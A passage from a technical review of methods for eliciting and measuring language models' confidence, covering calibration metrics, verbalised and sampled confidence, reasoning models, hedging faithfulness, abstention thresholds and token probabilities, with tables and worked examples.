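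They describe their expected calibration error (ECE) as an average of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, whereas the usual formula takes absolute gaps. They don't mention taking a square root afterwards, so it is unclear whether an ECE of 0.256 means a typical gap of about 26 percentage points or about 51. Their ECEs are safe to compare with one another, but not with those from other papers.

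Their AUC is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, so it isn't the AUROC either. It is roughly the average accuracy as the system goes from answering only the questions it is most confident about to answering all of them. A model that gave every answer the same confidence would score its own accuracy, rather than the 0.5 it would get on the AUROC. If it got six questions out of ten right, it would score 0.6. If it ranked those six above the four wrong ones, it would score about 0.89. A higher AUC can therefore come from more accurate answers as well as from confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

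The SciQ results, before any rescaling, show how differently the two measures can respond:

| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, one guess | ECE, four guesses | AUC, ten samples | AUC, one guess | AUC, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
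| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

For gpt-3.5-turbo, requesting four guesses cut the ECE by about three quarters compared with sampling, but the AUC hardly changed, so someone using these scores to decide which answers to withhold would have gained almost nothing. GPT-4 showed the same pattern. Requesting a single guess barely improved either model's ECE, so most of the benefit came from the extra guesses.

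Claude 1 is the clearest case in which asking for a number was not enough. With one guess, its stated confidence was worse than sampling on both ECE and AUC. With four guesses, its ECE fell below that of sampling, but its AUC was still only 0.667, compared with 0.786 for sampling. On TriviaQA, four guesses left its ECE almost unchanged and lowered its AUC from 0.915 to 0.814. Claude 2 was much better at stating its confidence, so this skill can change from one version of a model to the next.

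TruthfulQA is an exception in the other direction. With a single stated guess, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.462 to 0.622, and Claude 2's from 0.319 to 0.573. Perhaps a model that has absorbed a misconception repeats it in sample after sample, so sampling agreement is high for those wrong answers. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 used markedly less confident phrases on these questions than on the others, so its stated confidence seems to reflect some doubt that sampling agreement doesn't. Calibration was still poor, with ECEs of 0.350 for GPT-4 and 0.345 for Claude 2.

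Phrases did about as well as numbers. With the survey values, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.148, compared with 0.201 for a single numerical guess, and its AUC was almost the same. Moving the number to a second turn made things worse for gpt-3.5-turbo, whose ECE with one guess rose from 0.234 to 0.340. (Tian and colleagues' claim that their approach often more than halves the ECE applies to several guesses combined with rescaling, which needs labelled answers.)

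### Combining prompts with repeated sampling

Xiong and colleagues used harder questions, including arithmetic, dates, law and business ethics, and combined stated confidence with sampling. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence, the five models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, averaging an ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.520, and its AUROC of 0.513 was about the same as guessing.

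They then tried several other prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: working step by step, self-probing, giving several guesses, and breaking the problem into steps with a confidence for each. The last method multiplies the step confidences, so three steps at 90% give about 73% overall. No prompt was best in every case, but self-probing gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4, and giving several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

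Better prompts reduced ECE much more than they improved AUROC, and some of the reduction had little to do with self-assessment. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the answers right when it worked step by step, and it gave every answer 100% confidence, whether right or wrong. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, because it was rarely wrong, but its confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

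Sampling helped more with that problem. When GPT-3.5 worked step by step and stated its confidence once, its average AUROC over five question sets was 0.564. When Xiong and colleagues sampled five replies and used their agreement as the score, the average rose to 0.730. Nearly half of the gain came from GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. On the other four sets, AUROC averaged 0.68 for agreement among five replies and 0.67 for a single reply with several guesses. This may be because a model can recall alternative dates or legal answers within one reply, but usually has to redo a calculation to find a different result.

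It also means that asking for several guesses improved discrimination here, though it had hardly done so on SciQ. The comparison isn't exact, because the baseline involved step-by-step work and the questions were different, but the result suggests that prompts can change more than the level of confidence.

Xiong and colleagues also varied how they produced the five replies. Paraphrasing the question gave an average AUROC of 0.692, and adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ..." gave 0.696. The hint was meant to expose uncertain answers, because an unsure person may accept a wrong suggestion. Repeating the same prompt gave a higher AUROC than either method, although the hints gave a slightly lower ECE.

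Five replies can also carry five stated confidences. One way to use them is to give confident replies more weight in the vote. If $Y_i$ is the answer in reply $i$ and $C_i$ is its stated confidence, the combined score for an answer $Y$ is:

$$C(Y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}(Y_i = Y)\, C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i}$$

Suppose three of five replies give 1912 as the museum's opening year, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the other two give 1921, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. Plain agreement gives 1912 a score of 3/5 = 0.6. The weighted vote gives it 2.6/3.7, or about 0.70.

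A method called Pair-Rank ignores the stated numbers and uses only the order of the guesses. Each reply lists several guesses from most to least likely. The method looks for a probability $P$ for each answer that best explains these orderings, assuming that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability:

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}$$

If 1912 and 1921 are the only candidates, and 1912 comes first in four of five lists, the best fit gives it a probability of 0.8. The method assumes that a model may correctly rank two answers by likelihood even if its percentages are inflated.

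On GPT-4, Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069 over six question sets, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement. The figure of 0.028 that Xiong and colleagues highlight comes from the sports questions alone. The average AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.676 for Pair-Rank and 0.669 for the other two methods. The weighted vote had the highest AUROC on five of the six sets, but on GSM8K it fell to 0.41, worse than guessing. Xiong and colleagues recommend requesting several guesses, sampling repeatedly, and combining the replies with either Pair-Rank or the weighted vote. Pair-Rank looks safer, given the GSM8K result.

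### Reasoning before giving a number

Tian and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo with three versions of a chain-of-thought prompt, which instructs the model to write out its thinking. None consistently lowered its ECE. A step-by-step answer might be expected to improve stated confidence because it gives a model more chances to notice a problem, but in their main template they requested only a one-sentence explanation, which leaves few such chances.

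Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models built from the same base models. Each model had to choose one of ten confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count may be slightly off, because two of the six reasoning models have identical figures throughout the main results, which looks like a copying error.

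The most useful comparisons are on factual questions, where reasoning does little for accuracy. GLM-4 and its reasoning version, GLM-Z1, had almost the same accuracy on TriviaQA, but GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for GLM-4, and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.675. On NonambigQA, another factual set, GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate but still better on all three confidence measures. For the Qwen pair, most of the gain on TriviaQA was in the level of confidence. ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.042, while AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782.

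To find out which part of the reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of the Qwen-based model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had the model give its answer and confidence again. These are the TriviaQA results:

| Reasoning given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
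| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking damaged calibration the most. With only a direct argument for the answer left, the model was no better calibrated than with no reasoning, although its AUROC was somewhat higher. This may explain why Tian and colleagues saw no benefit in 2023. A one-sentence explanation has little room for alternatives, and an explanation that only supports the chosen answer gives no grounds for lowering confidence in it.

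Without the hedges, the model was more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues explain that it then gave nearly all its TriviaQA answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were usually right.

Non-reasoning models can get much of this benefit from a prompt. Yoon and colleagues gave three of them a few examples of a reasoning model's work, including its false starts, without changing the models themselves. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5's AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784, while its accuracy stayed at 70.9%. This is some of the better evidence that a prompt can improve discrimination as well as calibration.

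Podolak and Verma controlled the amount of reasoning directly, by cutting off a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model after a fixed number of tokens or adding "Wait," to make it continue. Over 270 questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning, 0.72 with about 200 tokens, and 0.85 with about 3,400. With more reasoning, the model also answered far more of the mathematics questions correctly, so the AUROCs for those questions are based on rather different sets of right and wrong answers. But on factual questions, where accuracy barely changed, 200 tokens still raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

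Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no stored measure of its confidence and can only determine its uncertainty by writing out possible answers. As evidence, they gave the model's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and had it estimate which answers the first model might settle on. The second model's uncertainty was almost as good at flagging errors as the first model's own stated confidence (0.84 compared with 0.85), so the reasoning text contains much of the relevant information. But the conclusion is stronger than an experiment on one model can support. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so they weren't simply the same signal, and an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning is low but above chance.

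### When more reasoning makes confidence worse

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, and found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Overconfidence grew as the amount of reasoning increased from low to medium to high, especially on the questions the models got wrong. Changing the prompt design made much less difference than it had for ordinary models. A second pass to find flaws in the reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

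*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also found that larger reasoning budgets increased overconfidence. The models had the unusual task of judging how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning can't supply a fact about expert opinion that the model never learned. Models that could search for evidence reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for reasoning models without search.

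These results conflict less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of it in models that already reasoned. When Yoon and colleagues made the models they tested reason for longer by adding "Wait,", calibration didn't reliably improve either. So some reasoning usually gives better calibration than none, but more of it doesn't reliably help. In a long chain, the model can compare several answers or keep adding arguments for the same wrong one.

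The papers also use different measures. Podolak and Verma report AUROC, while Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors. Both papers could be right, because a model could become more overconfident overall and still get better at ranking its answers. The type of task matters too. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that when models had to find as many correct solutions to a question as they could, longer reasoning went with lower, more appropriate confidence. Models with short reasoning stayed confident even as they missed more of the solutions.

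A model can also score well on any of these calibration measures because the questions are easy. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that pick the better of two replies. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained as a judge had an ECE of 0.007 for its stated confidence on RewardBench, an easy test, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. The model was generally very confident, and on RewardBench it was usually right.

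Confidence stated before reasoning also means something different from confidence stated after it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence that the model can solve the question from confidence that a particular answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering on 1,800 questions per subject area. Confidence stated afterward was usually better in both calibration and discrimination, but only modestly. The largest gains were in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that weren't apparent from the question.

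### Asking about effort and ability instead

All these methods try to get a better answer to the same request, but Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, changed the request. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence (the effort the task took, the model's understanding of it and its ability to do it), and three concerned feeling or motivation (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals). Confidence came last so that it wouldn't influence the other ratings. The prompt didn't define the terms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted to know only whether the ratings predict errors, and they don't claim that a language model literally exerts effort or has self-esteem.

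In tests of 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on 38 tasks from coding to moral judgement, ratings of low effort and high ability were good signs that an answer was right, usually better than high confidence. The ratings for feeling and motivation added little. Using each model's best single rating instead of confidence raised AUROC on the standard tasks by an average of 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points.

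These averages are somewhat inflated, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked the best of seven ratings for each model after seeing the results. Confidence was one of the seven, so the gain over it could never be negative. Someone who had to choose a rating in advance would sometimes choose the wrong one. Still, the best rating was nearly always effort or ability, which wouldn't happen if the ratings were noise.

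The advantage over a better confidence prompt was smaller. On a subset of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini reached an AUROC of 0.89 with its ability rating, the same as with a prompt for four guesses and their probabilities. The effort rating helped most in the two open models tested, where it beat every confidence prompt by a wide margin. A plain average of all seven ratings did worse than confidence alone, and combining them usefully required a function fitted on labelled answers.

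Effort ratings also had the best calibration, but an effort of 3 out of 10 isn't a probability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to convert the ratings to a common scale before calculating calibration error, so this result, unlike the AUROCs, depends on their conversion. Anyone who needs a percentage would first have to match the effort ratings to actual results.

One possible reason that asking about effort works better than asking about confidence is that models have learned to sound sure of themselves, as research on circuits that inflate stated confidence suggests, and an indirect question avoids this habit. Another is that effort ratings reflect how hard a question looks. The evidence is mixed but doesn't fully support the second explanation. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted errors after Bhattacharyya and colleagues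 controlled for question and answer length and for an outside estimate of difficulty.

Effort ratings were most informative when a question needed several steps of reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings did better when the model only had to recall a fact. That seems reasonable, since a model can produce a wrong date as easily as a right one. For the museum's opening year, asking about confidence directly may still be better.

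## Instructing the model to reflect on its certainty or to abstain

A confidence rating leaves the user to decide what to do with the answer. A prompt can also change the answer itself, by telling the model to word doubtful claims more cautiously, check its work along the way, or say "I don't know" when it is too unsure. These instructions work only if the model uses the information it has about its own reliability, which models often failed to do in the Delegate Game.

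### Matching the wording to the confidence

Most readers would trust "It opened in 1912" more than "I think it opened in 1912", even though both give the same date. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models for faithfulness, which means hedging the claims they are inconsistent about and stating the others plainly.

To measure it, they had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, split each reply into separate claims and rate how decisively each one was worded, from 0 to 1. They then sampled 20 more replies to the same question and counted each as 1 if Gemini judged that it supported the claim, 0.5 if it was unclear and 0 if it contradicted the claim. The average is the tested model's confidence in the claim. If 12 replies support 1912, two are unclear and six contradict it, the confidence is 13/20 = 0.65.

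The faithfulness of a reply with $N$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_N$ is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model replies, "The museum is in Leeds, and I think it opened in 1912." The claim about Leeds has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.95. The claim about the date has a decisiveness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.65. Both gaps are 0.05, so the reply's faithfulness is 0.95. Without "I think", the second gap would grow to 0.35 and the faithfulness would fall to 0.80.

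Gemini's ratings are only a rough substitute for readers' impressions. They correlated with human ratings at about 0.67 for short answers with hedges and 0.68 for longer texts.

A plain average over many replies would also overrate a model that is usually consistent. For example, a model that never hedges might have a confidence of 0.95 in 90 of its answers and 0.15 in the other ten. Its average faithfulness would be 0.87, although it stated all ten doubtful answers as facts. Liu and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten bins by confidence and weight the confidence levels equally. The model in this example has answers at only two levels, so it scores (0.95 + 0.15)/2 = 0.55. If its answers covered the whole range of confidence evenly, it would score 0.5.

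Most real models did about that badly. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, their average scores over ten question sets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often wrote no hedges even when their answers were very inconsistent. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the best prompt was chosen for each model and question set. No single wording worked best for every model. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues added 12 more elaborate strategies to the basic instruction, including worked examples, personas and promised rewards. The best of them raised a model's average by only about 0.08.

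### System prompts that describe self-awareness

MetaFaith is meant to make models express their confidence more faithfully. It uses a "master prompt" to have a strong model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the experiments) write a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The model under test then answers questions with this system prompt in place. Because the method only adds text, it also works on closed models, whose weights outsiders can't train.

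The master prompt can be used to generate different kinds of system prompt. The kind that worked best describes the model as highly sensitive to its own certainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. Another kind includes only the description, and a third tells the model to write down reflections on its thinking before it answers. Liu and colleagues generated 20 prompts of each kind to check that the results didn't depend on a lucky wording.

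With the description and the phrases together, the largest rise in any model's average faithfulness was 0.30 compared with no uncertainty instruction, and 0.24 compared with a basic one. Typical gains were smaller. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the 20 wordings gave very similar results. Human evaluators chose the MetaFaith replies over replies to the basic prompt in 83% of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues tested each part of the prompt separately, with four models on PopQA, to see which part mattered. A range in the table means that prompts written by GPT-4o and by Claude led to different averages.

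| Model | Basic prompt | Hedging phrases only | Self-awareness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

The description of self-awareness added only 0.03 to 0.07 when the model already had the phrases, though Liu and colleagues call it crucial. For GPT-4o-Mini, the phrases alone produced about two thirds of the total gain and the description alone about five sixths, so their effects largely overlap. Perhaps both just make the model hedge more.

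The score makes that possibility hard to rule out. If a model gives every claim the same mild hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, and its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two is 0.25, so its faithfulness is 0.75. That equals the best score in the table, even though the model hasn't distinguished doubtful claims from safe ones. GPT-4o-Mini's rise from 0.57 to 0.75 could therefore come from hedging the right claims, hedging everything, or a mixture. ECE has the same weakness.

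A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence would better test whether the hedges are in the right places. Liu and colleagues report such correlations for the simple prompts, using each model's averages on the different question sets. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.23, so the models' wording was at most weakly related to their consistency. The human preference for MetaFaith replies is encouraging but inconclusive, because people may just like a more cautious tone.

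### Faithful answers can still be wrong

A perfect faithfulness score doesn't show that an answer is right, because the formula doesn't include correctness. Suppose the museum opened in 1912, but the model has learned the wrong date and gives 1921 in all 20 samples. Its confidence is 1, so "It opened in 1921" is a perfectly faithful reply. Adding "I think" would lower the score, even though the hedge would be useful to the visitor.

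The results also show this gap. Across question sets, most models had only a weak correlation between faithfulness and ECE, which here measures how far sampling agreement differs from accuracy. For four of the 16 models, including GPT-4o-Mini, the correlation was above 0.4, so they tended to be more faithful on the question sets where their confidence was a worse guide to accuracy. Prompts that aim for accurate confidence don't necessarily improve faithfulness. For example, GPT-4o-Mini's faithfulness on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with Fact-and-Reflection, a method that has the model state relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence.

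Faithful wording gives users roughly the information they would get by asking the same question many times. This is convenient because few people do that, but it helps them spot errors only when the model's wrong answers are less consistent than its right ones.

### Telling the model to monitor its reasoning

Researchers can also prompt the model to catch mistakes before it replies. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) bases its prompt on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their own thinking. The model first plans by classifying the problem, listing the rules that apply and predicting the form of the answer. As it works, it tracks intermediate results and looks for errors. Finally, it checks its answer against the plan.

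Elenjical and colleagues compared this structured prompt with direct questions and ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They tested Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3-8B, which isn't one. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.7% with direct questions to 69.6% with the structured prompt, while Qwen's stayed at about 92%. They suggest that satisfying the prompt's many requirements distracted Llama from the mathematics. They also capped replies at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer ones.

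The structured prompt looked better on CorrectBench, where models have to find and fix logical errors. Llama's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 68.1%, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it to 75.0%. Qwen's rose from 79.0% to 82.6%, less than half a percentage point more than with step-by-step reasoning. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing out the reasoning, and the extra structure made Llama less accurate than step-by-step reasoning alone.

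In a blind comparison of 580 pairs of Qwen's replies, people judged the reply to the structured prompt more trustworthy about 84% of the time. They also judged that Qwen had corrected 50.0% of its initial errors with the structured prompt and 16.3% with the others. Those percentages are based on few errors, since the error rates of 4.1% and 7.4% imply about 12 corrections out of 24 errors with the structured prompt and 7 out of 43 with the others. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

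Elenjical and colleagues report whether the model fixes its errors and whether its reasoning looks trustworthy. They did not measure the calibration or discrimination of a confidence score. Readers may trust a reply full of checks more, even if the checks found nothing.

Telling a model to check its work can also improve its answers without improving its assessment of them. In an informal test that an independent researcher posted online, Claude Opus 4.5 stated its confidence on 12 multiplication problems, with numbers of 3 to 14 digits, before solving them. With a plain prompt, it gave up partway and got four right. When told to attempt every problem and to get the same answer by two methods, it got all 12 right, but it still gave itself less than a 1% chance on each of the six largest. The researcher ran each prompt only four times and discarded one run as an outlier, so the test only illustrates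 that models can be badly underconfident as well as overconfident.

### Abstaining below a stated threshold

Sometimes no answer is better than a hedged one. A user might accept a guess about a museum's opening year but not about a dose of medicine. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the required level of confidence in the prompt. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$ and gives the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer.

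That penalty makes the threshold the exact point at which answering starts to pay. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The denominator is positive, so the expected score is positive when $p > t$ and negative when $p < t$. Abstaining scores zero, so it is the best choice when $p < t$.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly prints this penalty as 2.) A model that is 60% likely to be right about the museum has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9.

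The same rule can take other forms. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the proposal, mostly give $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. The best choice is the same, because answering has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining has a certain score of $t$. A prompt can also state the points without the threshold. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 100 for a wrong one, so the model has to work out the threshold of 100/101, or about 99%, itself.

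A model can abstain at the right times without stating a number, and a researcher can check this by comparing its right answers, errors and abstentions at several thresholds. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule only provides an incentive and doesn't give the model knowledge of $p$.

The level of confidence matters here, even for a model that ranks its answers perfectly. Model C from the earlier toy example has a confidence of 0.95 in its six right answers and 0.85 in its four wrong ones. At $t = 0.75$, it would answer all ten questions and score 6 − 4 × 3 = −6. Model B, which has a confidence of 0.6 in every answer, would abstain every time and score 0. At $t = 0.9$, Model C would give only its six right answers and score 6, while Model B would still score 0.

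### Do models follow the threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, so the instruction had some effect. But at 0.75 and 0.9 they still gave so many wrong answers that all four scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining every time.

Results were better at $t = 0.5$, where a wrong answer loses one point. Kalai and colleagues also tried a consistency check in which the model answers twice independently, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average points per question.

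| Model | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty stated | Check, penalty not mentioned | Check, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised every score, by between 0.02 and 0.20 points. The consistency check alone did at least as well for every model except Grok 4, which scored 0.01 lower with it. The check was clearly better for GPT-5, so GPT-5 had useful information about its errors that the instruction alone didn't draw out. Combining the two methods worked best.

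Models are very sensitive to how a prompt words the abstention rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models with instructions to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases, 13 got it to abstain on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. The main experiment used the wording that produced the most abstention at that threshold.

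A high rate of abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and eight other open models with up to 32 billion. Some prompts contained only the rule and its threshold. Others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the percentages of questions on which models abstained:

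| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With added line, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 67 | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The added line made the models abstain far more often, but changing the threshold had little effect. With only the rule, the small models abstained slightly less often at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. Even without the rule, the added line raised the small models' average abstention rate from 4% to 54%. A researcher who tested only one threshold could easily mistake this response to wording for good judgement about risk.

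Individual answers support the same conclusion. If a model's confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold, a model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Given only the rule, the small models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%. Moon cautions that the threshold itself could change a model's confidence, so some of these cases may not be violations.

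With the added line, almost constant abstention could be reasonable, because a model that gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct should abstain at all three thresholds. The final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions at $t = 0.5$, and when the prompt forced it to answer them, it got 32% right. But this doesn't explain models such as Phi-4, which abstained on about 40% of questions and could have abstained on many more.

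Moon also tested whether the models abstained poorly only because they didn't know their chances of being right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 small versions averaged 0.037, compared with 0.182 when the prompt posed the same problem without a question or an answer. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 with its own answer present, but its abstention still barely changed with the threshold in the ordinary test. These models therefore have trouble applying the rule as well as estimating their chances, so better self-knowledge alone wouldn't fix their abstention.

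Moon's results don't directly apply to the larger commercial models. When Moon tested the final versions of the four small models on a revised version of SimpleQA, none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas Kalai and colleagues' four models did respond to higher thresholds. The larger models are apparently better at adjusting to the stakes, although both groups scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Larger models can also abstain too often. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which would make sense only if it assigned nearly half its answers less than a 10% chance of being right.

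Splitting the task into steps seems to help models decide when to abstain. According to Moon's review of earlier work, leading models made better choices when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. The review also covers RiskEval, a test in which models hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty changed. Their results improved when the researchers applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards.

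With selective answering, ordinary software does this last step, so raising the threshold never leads to more answers. When Moon did this with scores corrected on labelled answers, the small models answered 46% of questions at $t = 0.5$, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, they earned clearly more points than with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon corrected the scores on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA with a threshold of 0.75, the models again did worse than if they had always abstained.

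## Reading confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens

A model assigns a probability to each token of its reply, even when it ignores a stated threshold or writes "95%" after every answer. Software can turn those probabilities into a confidence score without changing the prompt, and often without generating more text.

### Multiple choice

The easiest case is a question with options A to D. The software looks at the position where the model writes its letter and reads the probability of each option there. Suppose the model gives A 0.63, B 0.18, C 0.045 and D 0.045. These add up to only 0.90, because the model also gave some probability to other tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. Dividing each figure by 0.90 gives 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. The largest, 0.70, is the confidence in A. (It may well be too high after post-training.)

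Entropy, which Ackerman used in the Delegate Game, takes all four figures into account:

$$H = -(0.70\ln 0.70 + 0.20\ln 0.20 + 2 \times 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.87$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms, and the maximum for four options is about 1.39.

Top probability and entropy can disagree about which answers are most doubtful. If a model gives 0.70 to one option and 0.30 to another, the entropy is 0.61. If it gives 0.70 to one option and 0.10 to each of three others, the top probability is the same but the entropy is 0.94. Only the top probability can be calibrated as it stands, because it estimates the chance that the answer is right. Entropy can rank answers, but an entropy of 0.94 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

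### Longer answers

For the earlier answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product was 0.36 and the geometric mean about 0.71. Software computes the geometric mean by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities (−0.105, −0.223 and −0.693) and exponentiating the result, −0.341.

This correction for length, known as normalisation, can also mislead, because adding predictable words to an answer can raise its score. Suppose a model gives the museum's opening year, 1912, a probability of 0.5, and the year is a single token. If the model replies with only the year, the product and the geometric mean are both 0.5. If it writes a full sentence with five more tokens, each at 0.95, the product falls to 0.39 and the geometric mean rises to 0.85, though the model is no surer of the date.

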